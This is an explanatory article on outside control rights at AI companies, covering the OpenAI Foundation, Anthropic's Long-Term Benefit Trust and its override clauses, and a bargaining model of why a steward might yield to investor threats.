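# When Outside Control Rights over AI Companies Work

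## What are outside control rights, and which AI companies have them?

An outside control right is a legal power over a company held by someone with no financial stake in it. Such powers range from choosing the whole board of directors to blocking one kind of decision. Two of the leading AI developers have granted such rights. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, which makes ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust with five seats elects most of the board.

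Both companies needed a great deal of investors' money to build a technology whose dangers they discuss openly, and investors usually expect a say in return. Someone who earns nothing from a product launch may find it easier to hold back a product that looks unsafe, but people disagree about whether it works out that way. The legal scholar Gad Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Arizona State Law Journal, 2026) that outside control rights can protect the public under particular conditions, which nobody should take for granted.

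### What a share carries

An ordinary share carries economic rights and control rights. Economic rights entitle the holder to part of any dividend, and to part of the price if somebody buys the company. Control rights are powers to decide for the company or to choose the people who decide. For most stockholders that means voting for directors. The board of directors picks and oversees the chief executive, who runs the business. When Anthropic explained its trust in 2023, it pointed out that this default strongly favors financial interests, because only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and directors often take part of their pay in stock.

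The bundle makes sense because founders know far more about their technology than their investors do, and a board seat lets investors monitor the company and stop founders from enriching themselves at its expense. Weiss describes how control usually shifts gradually from founders to investors as a startup raises money. Founders begin with all the control. Each venture capital fund (a fund that buys stakes in young companies) that leads a big investment round then tends to take a board seat, and investors also negotiate vetoes over large decisions.

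But a company can issue several classes of stock with different rights. Founders have long used this to stay in charge after selling most of the company. They still own plenty of ordinary stock, so they gain when the company's value rises. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

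An outside control right completely separates control of a company from a financial stake in it. Suppose a company has a million ordinary shares and one special share. The ordinary shares receive all the dividends and elect three directors, while the special share receives no money and elects four. The holder of the special share therefore chooses a majority of the board but gains nothing financially if the company triples in value.

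### Stewards, and two kinds of control

Weiss calls the holder of such a right an "Alignment Steward", or steward for short. A steward is a person or body with no financial stake that holds control rights to protect a public purpose. The term was "Alignment Champion" in an ECGI blog summary of an earlier draft.

A steward is supposed to represent people outside the company and owe the position to neither its founders nor its investors. This differs from the role of the independent director many startups already have, who is neither a founder nor an investor and usually serves to break ties between them. Founders and investors choose that director together and keep them only as long as they like, and all of them want the company to make money. A steward's power can range from complete control to a veto on certain matters to an advisory role. Weiss imagines professional stewards who would each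 serve many startups at once, which a small company might find cheaper than setting up its own arrangement.

Much of the argument about stewards depends on the difference between having the legal power to decide and getting your way. Formal control is power that a charter, contract or statute gives. For example, if a tennis club's rules let members vote out the treasurer, the members have formal control over the treasurer. Informal control comes from being able to withhold something that others need. If only one cook in a small restaurant can make the dishes people come for, the owner will hesitate before changing the menu against the cook's wishes, even if the cook owns no part of the restaurant.

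Money, skilled people and computing power are the things worth withholding in an AI company. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it in November 2023. Five days later, with almost all the staff threatening to quit, the board reinstated him.

### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab whose backers had pledged $1 billion in donations. That turned out to be far too little for the computing and salaries its plans required. In March 2019 it announced a "capped profit" structure, in which a business controlled by the nonprofit could take investors' money.

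Weiss describes OpenAI's structure as of August 2024. A limited liability company, OpenAI Global, raised the capital and employed the people who worked on commercial projects. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI Global through intermediate companies, so the nonprofit's board was in effect the board of the business. A majority of its directors held no OpenAI equity. Microsoft, which had reportedly committed more than $13 billion, got a nonvoting observer at board meetings and later gave up that role.

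The cap limited investors' economic rights. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. Later investors had lower caps, according to press reports. OpenAI's nonprofit never quite fitted the definition of a steward, because it had a claim on the profits itself. It came close because the money was for a charitable mission and most of its directors had no equity.

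In late 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation and replacing the nonprofit's full control with a block of shares. Reports attributed the plan to investors' expectations. The plan met fierce opposition, including an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, in which AI researchers and legal scholars, three Nobel laureates among them, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. OpenAI revised the plan in May 2025 and finished the restructuring that October. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all the directors of the business, now a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. Everyone with equity now has ordinary stock that grows with the company's value. Weiss cautiously reads this as a sign that OpenAI has dropped or altered the caps.

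The nonprofit kept control of OpenAI's business, but its control is somewhat different. The business used to be a limited liability company, whose founding agreement can include almost any duty the parties choose, and OpenAI's agreement required the business to pursue the nonprofit's mission. The business is now a Delaware corporation, where the board runs the company. By default, a controlling stockholder can replace directors it disagrees with but cannot give them orders, so the nonprofit's power is now mostly to choose the directors.

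Not all of the Foundation's directors are outsiders either. In February 2026 its board included Altman, who runs the business that the Foundation oversees, alongside a machine learning professor, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony.

### What a public benefit corporation requires of directors

Both companies are now public benefit corporations, a legal form that does less than it may seem to. On the common reading of Delaware law, directors of an ordinary corporation must serve the stockholders, and may look after customers, employees or the public only as a way of making stockholders richer in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. The public benefit in Anthropic's charter is to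 develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

Under the statute, directors must balance competing interests, but they decide how much weight to give each. They meet this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If a board learns that a new model could help criminals break into computer systems, for example, it could delay the release for three months and lose the revenue, or release on time with a few safeguards. Either decision would probably meet the standard if the directors studied the matter honestly.

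The public benefit form therefore lets directors favour safety but does not press them to. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023, when it wrote that public benefit status did not make its directors accountable to anyone except stockholders, and gave this as its reason for adding a trust. Weiss thinks the form adds little even to what directors are permitted to do, since directors of an ordinary corporation can nearly always argue that unsafe products are bad for business, and courts rarely second-guess them. A company can also adopt the form without adding any outside control. Elon Musk's xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation, and that status alone put no steward over it.

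### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's first investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would begin electing directors in 2023. Before the committee elected anyone, Anthropic reworked it into the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

Trustees normally manage a trust for the benefit of particular people, but the LTBT is a purpose trust, so its trustees manage it to pursue the aim stated in Anthropic's charter. It has five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. The trustees, who were joined by former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke in July 2026, hold no equity in the company (Anthropic, 2026).

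The trust's power comes from Class T, a special class of stock that only the trust can hold. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the designers' account published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It phased in this power because it wanted time to correct an experiment and believed that a young company runs better when few parties help govern it. At the same time, it created a board seat for its newer investors.

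Class T stock also gave the trust advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. Weiss describes the trust's early position as "blocking power on specific matters", which seems too strong. Anthropic and the designers both described a right to receive notice, which lets trustees object to a plan but not vote to stop it.

Anthropic expected the trust to address major questions that rarely come up, such as whether the company's leaders had enough reason to check future models for catastrophic risks when a rival might get to market first. It did not expect the trust to take part in ordinary commercial decisions.

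By 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists the board's members as of early October. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was empty. The trust's directors therefore made up three of the six sitting members, and would not be a majority until the trustees filled the empty seat. In a tie, the chief executive had the deciding vote.

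Anthropic then rearranged its stock for its Nasdaq listing in November 2026, so descriptions from before that autumn are out of date. The offering, which Anthropic (2026) declared closed on 20 November, consisted of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. The company sold most of them, and existing holders sold the rest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that contains the prospectus, describes five classes of stock. The table adds some details from Lichtenberg about who holds each class.

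| Class | Who holds it | What it may vote on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the co-founders also own some | All general stockholder matters, one vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
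| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | All general stockholder matters, with 50.1% of votes, including the election of the remaining directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Vonk (2026) reviewed the documents after trading began and reports in *Anthropic goes public* that the resulting board has four directors for the trust and three for the founders. Investors no longer have a reserved seat. People who buy Class A stock get a vote that, according to the filing, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome".

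Class T and Class F are each a single share with votes and no claim on money, but only Class T belongs to a steward. Class F belongs to the co-founders, who each also own about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they still have a very large interest in how the company does. The listing divided formal control between a steward and a group of insiders, and left outside investors with little of it.

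That division may shift because the Class F share can lapse, while Class T has no expiry date. Class F lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the holding company. Until it lapses, if most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run Anthropic for a long time and the trust to run it after enough of them have left. Until then, he thinks, founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

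### Weiss's two tests

Weiss argues that a steward makes a company safer only if two conditions hold. The steward's rights on paper must give it actual control, and the steward must be less likely than the company's insiders to harm society through decisions about safety and ethics. The existence of either structure doesn't prove that these conditions are met.

A steward can pass one test and fail the other. A foundation may judge every risk correctly but be unable to act because the company would collapse if its main investor left. A trust may have firm control of the company but use it to stop a harmless product and allow a dangerous one. Having no financial interest helps with decisions that greed would distort, but stewards are still as likely as anyone to make honest mistakes, which also do harm.

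Weiss treats whether outside control is worth its drawbacks as a separate question. Investors who give up control may insist on a lower share price, and founders may put less into a company that can replace them on debatable safety grounds. OpenAI and Anthropic were attractive enough to secure unusual terms, but Weiss doubts that an average startup would be.

From the first test he derives conditions about dependence. A steward has a better chance where the company relies less on:

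- investors' capital;
- the knowledge of its founders;
- computing power from strategic partners, which are usually large technology companies that want something besides a financial return.

The second test yields conditions about judgment. A steward is more likely to decide well where:

- the particular stewards are exceptionally competent;
- the technology is relatively mature, so that its behaviour and risks have settled down;
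- overseeing it takes mainly policy skill (foreseeing legal, ethical and social effects) rather than technical skill (understanding how a system works and how it may fail);
- outsiders can, for whatever other reason, understand and monitor it without much difficulty.

Weiss offers these conditions as examples of favourable settings. He does not rank them, say how low dependence must be, or say whether a steward needs all of them, though his conclusion refers to cases "when everything lines up". The conditions are best treated as predictions, because Weiss bases them on what scholars know about how startups divide power and money. He does not use the results of OpenAI and Anthropic, since two companies are too few to generalise from. The conditions appear discouraging for both companies, which build large general-purpose models that take more capital and computing than startups have traditionally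 needed.

Weiss's conditions also assume that the steward still has its rights when it needs to use them. He mentions that large enough majorities of Anthropic's stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but he does not list durability as a condition. It should probably come first, because a steward whom others can remove at will has no real control, no matter how little the company depends on anyone's money.

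## Can a steward's rights be removed or overridden?

A steward's rights can be removed or overridden at both Anthropic and OpenAI, though it would be hard at either. A very large majority of stockholders can reportedly end Anthropic's trust, and employees can block the trust's choice for one of its four board seats. OpenAI's Foundation holds its powers partly under agreements with two state attorneys general, which the signatories could change.

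An override clause lets others remove a steward, cancel its rights or reverse its choices. Such a clause may make no difference for years, until the steward and those who can use the clause disagree. Anyone assessing a steward's rights therefore has to consider what the terms would allow in a dispute.

### Who picks the trustees

Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO*, citing the final prospectus, that Anthropic's trustees elect their successors by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Trustees can renew their one-year terms without limit. One of the five places was empty when Anthropic filed the prospectus, so three of the four trustees could decide who joined.

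The company can comment on a candidate for trustee but apparently cannot reject one. Under the original terms, the trustees had to consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments and consider their views. No outsider seems able to dismiss a trustee either. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026) that choosing the five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (*As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

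Trustees also need information about the company to use their power sensibly. Anthropic's trustees can request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, according to a 2023 article in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by John Morley, a Yale law professor, and two partners at Anthropic's outside law firm. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

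### A dispute over one director

Suppose the trustees vote to replace a director they elected because they concluded she was careless about a risky launch. The result depends on which seat she holds.

The trust has no say over the three seats that the founders' special share controls. It elects the other four directors, and for three of those its decision appears to be final. The fourth seat is different. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of TechCrunch's reporting on the October filing, describes a "designated" director among the trust's four. If the director in our example holds that seat, the dispute runs like this:

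1. The trustees vote to remove her without cause, which means that they don't accuse her of misconduct.
2. The board's nominating committee either approves the removal, and she leaves, or refuses and puts the question to the company's employees.
3. The employees vote. If they side with the trustees, she leaves. If they side with the committee, she stays.
4. If she has left, the trustees nominate a successor. The committee can object again, and the employees then vote on the nominee.

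The procedure does not seem to cover removal for cause, so trustees could probably act alone if they could show misconduct. But a disagreement about how much risk to accept isn't misconduct, and that is the kind of disagreement the trust exists for.

Zinner's account shows that the extra approval requirement for one seat remained in place after the listing. The employees probably vote through their Class E stock. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had already reported a plan for employee stock that would break ties on some corporate issues.

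The trust needs the designated director's seat for its majority, because it can freely fill only three of the seven seats and the founders control another three. If the two groups split over whether to delay a model, the designated director decides. Mowshowitz is probably referring to this when he writes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help.

Employees can keep an incumbent in the seat or block a nominee, but neither they nor the founders can appoint their own candidate, so "overrule" is slightly too strong, at least for this procedure. If employees kept rejecting nominees, the seat would stay empty and the board could split three to three. The chief executive broke ties before the listing, and if that rule still holds, an empty seat favours the founders.

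The committee's membership also matters, because the committee decides whether there is a vote. Nasdaq usually requires an independent nominating committee, but it exempts a company if someone controls most of its board, as the trust does at Anthropic. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president and co-founder Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Boards normally choose the members of their own committees, so the trust's four directors could perhaps change this committee's membership. In our dispute, though, the trustees want to remove one of those four.

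### The 85% clause

The employee vote can only affect one seat. A different clause could end the trust altogether. Morley and his co-authors listed three ways to make important changes to the trust or its rights:

- the trustees and the stockholders agree on the change;
- the trustees and the board agree on it, which was possible only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of directors;
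- a supermajority of stockholders makes the change alone.

The first way needs the trustees' consent. The second is presumably no longer available, because the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. Only the third is an override. The article gave no figure for the supermajority but said it would rise over time.

According to a late-October 凤凰网 report based on the preliminary listing filing, the trust will last until 85% of ordinary stockholders vote to end it, or until it chooses to withdraw and the board approves. Reporting from after the listing confirms the trust's four seats but not the 85% figure, so that figure is only likely.

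It is also unclear how the founders' 50.1% vote would count towards the 85%. There are two plausible readings.

On one reading, every general vote counts, including those of the founders' special share. All the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the votes, so nobody could reach the 85% needed to abolish the trust without the founders. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points on top of their own 50.1%, which is about 70% of the Class A votes.

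On the other reading, only Class A votes count. The special share then makes no difference, and the founders vote only the ordinary stock they own. Any group with more than 15% of the Class A votes could save the trust. The phrase "ordinary stockholders" fits this reading better. The Chinese summary mentions the 85% vote while describing what happens after the founders' special control has ended, so stockholders might not be able to use it before then.

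Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owns 13.4%. Under either reading, they would probably have no vote, because their shares are Class N. If they sold to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares would generally convert to Class A and the buyer would get a vote.

The listing probably made the clause harder to use. In a private company, a few funds and founders who hold most of the stock can settle a matter like this in one meeting. A public company has many small stockholders, many of whom never vote. If the clause requires 85% of all outstanding votes, rather than 85% of votes cast, even a popular proposal could fail.

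According to its filing, Anthropic has planned for the loss of Class T, the trust's special stock, "to preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL reports that even if Class T passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. This is a weak fallback because those provisions let directors decide how much weight to give safety.

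### Was the trust powerless?

People argued about the override clause for more than two years without knowing its terms. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post that also appeared on the blog AI Lab Watch, said that Anthropic had not published the trust's details and that the company's stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust. The post also said Anthropic had never shown publicly that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

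The post's main claim was only that anyone who read the trust agreement might see at once that the trust had no real power. It also noted that the trust has to act against people with enormous sums at stake, which is hard to arrange. A well-meaning lawyer could easily draft an agreement that left the trustees weak in practice.

This worry was reasonable at the time, because outsiders knew that a supermajority could end the trust but not how large it had to be. If the threshold had been 60% and a few investors had held that much, they could have ended the trust whenever they agreed to. On 22 October 2026, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, a Wall Street Journal article that ran in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

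Later disclosures answered much of the objection. loops read the company's charter as of early October and found no provision that let other stockholders override the trust. Turning Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops inferred from this that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement. If the 85% figure is right, no single investor or small group appears able to reach the threshold.

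The disclosures also revealed that employees can block one director, a limit the post had not mentioned. This is now a more practical obstacle for the trustees than the 85% vote, because it requires only a committee's refusal and one staff ballot.

Some of the objection still stands. loops noticed that the trust appeared to be party to a separate voting agreement that might require it to appoint directors in certain ways. That agreement was not public in early October. There is also no public example of the trust using its power against the wishes of the founders or the stockholders. The trust has been slow to use its power to appoint directors at all. Jay Kreps, whom it had appointed, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October.

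"Powerless" no longer seems to describe the trust's formal rights correctly. A US president still has a veto even though two thirds of each house of Congress can override it. The veto would be worth little only if one hostile party held two thirds of both houses. Similarly, the 85% clause would make the trust's rights worth little if one group could reach 85% without much help. Only the founders have a head start, and although they created the trust, they may not always support it.

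### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's business. With one vote per share, it could lose any contested election for the board, so its control depends on a separate right to appoint and remove every director. Stokel-Walker reports that the Foundation keeps this right under a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general.

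State attorneys general supervise charities, which gave them a way to challenge OpenAI's restructuring. A memorandum dated 27 October 2025 records the conditions on which California agreed not to object. Delaware's attorney general completed her own review a day later.

California's memorandum also covers decisions by the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

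Anthropic's trust has no comparable power. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's filing rules out any trustee authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can replace directors, who can then instruct the executives, but this may take too long to affect a release decision. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring Anthropic's executives to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

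OpenAI's committee has to step in for its veto to matter. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal staff group, first assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. That decision stands unless the committee steps in, so it has to learn of a problem early enough and be willing to contradict the chief executive.

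The Foundation's power over directors has a different weakness because many of the Foundation's own directors also sit on the business's board. If that board has been reckless, many of its members would be among those deciding whether to remove it. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, also sees a temptation for directors who serve on both boards. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," she told Stokel-Walker.

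OpenAI has partly addressed this problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings as an observer without a vote. Both can therefore judge the business's board without judging themselves, but the Foundation's other directors could still outvote them on whether to dismiss anyone.

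Because the memorandum is an agreement, the two sides that made it could presumably agree to change it. Fortune (2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI will ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 terms. OpenAI would have to persuade a public official, but it would probably not need the consent of its staff, critics or the public. Voters elect the attorneys general of both states, and a successor might care less about the commitments than the official who negotiated them.

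The arrangement still has one clear advantage over a clause in a trust agreement, because stockholders cannot vote away a promise to a public official, however many shares they hold. An attorney general who released OpenAI from its commitments would also have to defend that decision in public.

### Who can go to court

A right that nobody can enforce depends on everyone's goodwill, a concern central to the open letter *Not for Private Gain*. The signatories argued that OpenAI's structure before its restructuring put the charitable purpose ahead of profit and gave the nonprofit's directors a legal duty to pursue that purpose. The attorneys general could enforce the duty in court. The signatories objected that the proposed corporation would give up these protections, benefiting investors at the public's expense.

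Their argument is strong because it does not assume that OpenAI's leaders are bad people. Even sincere leaders face pressure from investors and rivals, and a duty that a public official can enforce gives them a reason to resist it. The letter's opponents could reply that a written duty had little effect in November 2023. But OpenAI did drop its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and Aprill thinks the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

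Morley and his co-authors write that Anthropic can enforce the terms of its trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's stock for long enough. They mention no such role for a public official or for members of the public.

If trustees grow lazy, re-elect one another every year and never question a launch, the parties with the clearest right to sue them would be the company they are supposed to check and investors who may be happy with the situation. An attorney general has no stake in the company, so is better placed to object to a steward that does too little. But attorneys general have many other duties, and outsiders may not see the problem. As Aprill says of OpenAI, it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

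Morley and his co-authors make a more modest case for formal rights. They wanted the trust to be both durable and flexible. To make it durable, they wrote the trustees' power into the company's stock and used the same amendment rules in every document, so nobody could get around the trust by changing whichever document was easiest to amend. The override clause supplies some of the flexibility.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked the company's lawyer Brian Israel whether the same could happen there. He told them it could not, TIME reports. That answer would reassure a customer who fears sudden upheaval, but less so someone who hopes the trust's directors would dismiss a chief executive if they had good reason to.

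### Why stewards might need an override

Trustees who choose their own successors normally answer to nobody. Without an override, four or five people could hold the power to pick most of Anthropic's board indefinitely, even if they fell out with one another or came under the influence of a rival or a government. Morley and his co-authors call the stockholders' supermajority vote "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions.

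Fortune reports on a paper whose author prefers Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors can end the trust. He thinks OpenAI's 2023 directors harmed both the investors and the mission. He told Fortune that the Foundation's current directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". In his view, OpenAI's steward has too few checks, whereas the worry in the forum post was that Anthropic's had too many.

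Both fears can be reasonable, because an override works equally well against a foolish steward and a wise but unpopular one. A high threshold helps separate the two cases. If trustees did something plainly absurd, such as closing the company over a trivial fault, 85% of stockholders might well unite against them. If they delayed a profitable model on evidence that experts disputed, some stockholders would probably side with them, and 15% would be enough to protect the trust.

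Whatever the threshold, though, stockholders cast the votes. They lose money when trustees stop a harmless product, so they have much more reason to act then than when trustees approve a dangerous product that sells well. A stockholder override therefore mostly corrects stewards who are too cautious and does little about stewards who are too lax, although laxity may do the public more harm.

The reported 85% vote can only end the trust, so stockholders who think that two trustees are incompetent cannot use it to replace those two. A narrower clause might let a court replace trustees who had failed in their duties without changing the trust's rights. The employee vote is also narrower, since it can block a choice without cancelling the right to choose.

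Anthropic's designers wanted the required supermajority to grow as the company gained experience with the trust and as its technology became more powerful. That order makes sense because nobody knows at first whether a new trust's trustees are any good, and making them easy to remove limits the damage they can do. Later, there is more money to gain from removing them, and removing them for the wrong reasons would do the public more harm.

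## Why might a steward with full legal control still give way?

A steward whom nobody can remove or overrule may still give way, because refusing could destroy a company that the steward thinks does more good than harm. This can happen even if the steward isn't weak, corrupt or badly informed. Weiss shows this with a small bargaining model in which the steward wants only what is best for society.

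### Three products and one threat

In the model, a young company with very little cash is developing its first product. The product's net social value, V, is its benefit to society minus its harm. A safety feature would add 10 to V but make the product somewhat less profitable. The steward has full control, so it can order the feature. But the company depends on one investor, who cares only about profit and threatens to withhold all further funding unless the company releases the product at once, without the feature. If the company closes, society gets no product and V is 0.

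The threat removes the option of releasing the product with the feature. The steward can either release it without the feature, which is worth V, or let the company close. Weiss works through three values of V.

| V | Value with the feature | Choice without a threat | Choice under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing (0) | Let the company close (0) | 0 |
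| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature (5) | Let the company close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature (15) | Release without the feature (5) | 10 |

If the product is worth −15 to society without the feature, it is still harmful with the feature. The steward would block it anyway, so the threat changes nothing. At −5, the feature would turn a harmful product into a useful one. The steward won't release the harmful version, so the company closes and society loses a product worth 5. At 5, the product does some good even without the feature. Closing the company would end that good, so the steward gives way and society loses the 10 that the feature would have added.

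The steward gives way only when V is 5, but the threat also does harm when V is −5. Judging a steward only by how often it gives way misses that harm.

The same reasoning works for a feature of any value, g. Without a threat, society gets V + g or 0, whichever is larger. Under the threat it gets V or 0, whichever is larger. The loss is the difference:

- 0 if V is at or below −g;
- V + g if V lies between −g and 0;
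- g if V is 0 or more.

People inside one company can disagree about which case they are in. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes an exchange at OpenAI after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director answered that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". That answer makes sense if the company would do more harm than good when run the way its managers wanted.

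Ilya Sutskever, a director, supported the dismissal but later signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He testified in May 2026 that he signed it to try to save the company from destruction, Fortune (2026) reports. The dispute concerned a chief executive rather than a safety feature, and the directors' motives are still unclear. But the choice Sutskever described closely resembles the one Weiss's steward makes when V is 5.

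### When the company might survive a refusal

Weiss assumes that a refusal is certain to close the company. In practice, the investor might back down, or someone else might provide the money. This reference therefore extends Weiss's analysis by adding a chance, q, that the company survives a refusal and releases the product with the feature.

A steward that refuses gets V + g with probability q, and otherwise 0, so refusing is worth q(V + g) on average. Giving way is worth V. If V is positive, the steward should refuse only if q is greater than V/(V + g).

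With V = 5 and g = 10, the threshold is 5/15, or 1/3. With V = 50 and the same g, it is 50/60, or 5/6. If the company has an even chance of surviving, refusing is worth 7.5 on average for the product worth 5, so the steward should refuse. For the product worth 50, refusing is worth 30 on average, which is less than 50, so the steward should give way.

A more valuable product therefore gives the person making the threat more leverage, because the steward has more to lose. This is a problem for AI companies, whose founders often expect their technology to bring enormous benefits. An investor can also gain leverage by exaggerating the product's value. If the steward believes that a product worth 5 is worth 50, it will give way to threats it ought to resist.

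The steward has more reason to refuse when the safety feature at stake is more valuable. If V is 50 and the feature would add 50, the steward should refuse whenever the company has a better than even chance of surviving. If the feature would add only 1, the steward should give way unless that chance is above about 98%.

When V is negative, giving way does harm and closing the company does none, so the steward should refuse whatever the odds. A chance of survival still helps society. With V = −5, g = 10 and even odds, the average loss falls from 5 to 2.5.

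Weiss's account of startup finance suggests that q is often low. When existing investors refuse to provide more money, others may take this as a sign that something is wrong, so funding a startup in stages gives its investors a great deal of power.

A company can also survive a refusal while the steward loses its position. OpenAI's board said on 19 November 2023 that it "firmly stands by its decision" to dismiss Altman, but it gave way three days later, and most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal left. Fried and Reiter argue that the stand appears to have backfired, since Altman stayed and several of the researchers most concerned with safety eventually left. Even if other reasons contributed to those departures, a steward shouldn't count this kind of survival as a success. If new directors take over and release the product without the feature, society gets V, just as if the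 old directors had given way at once, and may also lose some careful directors.

### Would the investor really do it?

An investor that closes a company usually loses money too. Suppose its stake will be worth $100 million if the product has the safety feature and $110 million if it doesn't. Closing the company would cost the investor $100 million to punish a decision that cost it $10 million. Once the steward has refused to drop the feature, a sensible investor would accept it and keep the $100 million. A steward that understands this can refuse with some confidence.

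The calculation changes if the company needs more money. Suppose it will close unless the investor puts in another $105 million. The investor's stake would be worth $100 million with the feature and $110 million without it, so the investor should pay only if the feature is dropped. Its threat to walk away if the feature stays is believable because it would do that anyway. The money it invested earlier is gone in either case and shouldn't affect the decision.

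Before giving way, a steward should find out what the investor would lose by leaving. An investor who has not yet paid gives up only a chance of profit. According to Fried and Reiter, SoftBank reportedly made new funding for OpenAI conditional on replacing the capped-profit company with an uncapped one. SoftBank could withhold money much more easily than destroy a company it already partly owned.

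People and companies with alternatives can also make believable threats. In November 2023 Microsoft said it would hire Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, so employees could threaten to resign without risking unemployment. Microsoft might have kept many of the people it valued even if OpenAI had collapsed. A supplier that withholds computing can often sell it to another customer.

Reputation can make an otherwise foolish threat believable. A fund with stakes in fifty startups might accept a loss on one to convince the other forty-nine that it carries out its threats. Weiss's example has only one investor, one company and one threat, so it leaves out this motive.

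### What happens after the first concession

A steward that gives way once may face the same threat again. Suppose a product is worth 5 without safety features, and each of its ten safety features adds 1, for a total of 15. Suppose also that the company has an even chance of surviving any refusal by the steward.

If the investor demands the removal of all ten features at once, the steward should refuse, because refusing is worth 7.5 on average and giving way is worth 5. But suppose the investor asks for one feature at a time. Giving up the first leaves a product worth 14, while refusing is still worth 7.5, so the steward agrees. For the same reason, it agrees to every later demand, including the last, where giving way is worth 5 and refusing is worth 3. The steward ends up with the product worth 5 that it would have rejected at the start.

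Each concession was reasonable on its own. The steward's mistake was to judge the first demand without considering what would come next. If it had expected all ten demands, it would have refused the first, provided a refusal could settle the matter.

A steward might also give way to protect the company's future. In Weiss's example, an ideal steward never releases a product that does more harm than good, because the company has only one product and society loses nothing else if the company closes. But suppose the company would go on to make other products worth 20 to society. Releasing a product worth −5 to stay in business would then leave society with 15, compared with 0 if the company closed. A well-meaning steward might therefore knowingly release a harmful product for the sake of what the company could do later, and the same argument might then be made for the next product.

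### If a rival would release the product anyway

Closing a company does not always keep its kind of product off the market. Fried and Reiter expect that if only one or two AI companies have stewards, the rest will rush to take the profitable opportunities those companies give up. A steward therefore has to compare its company's product with what a rival would release, rather than with no product at all.

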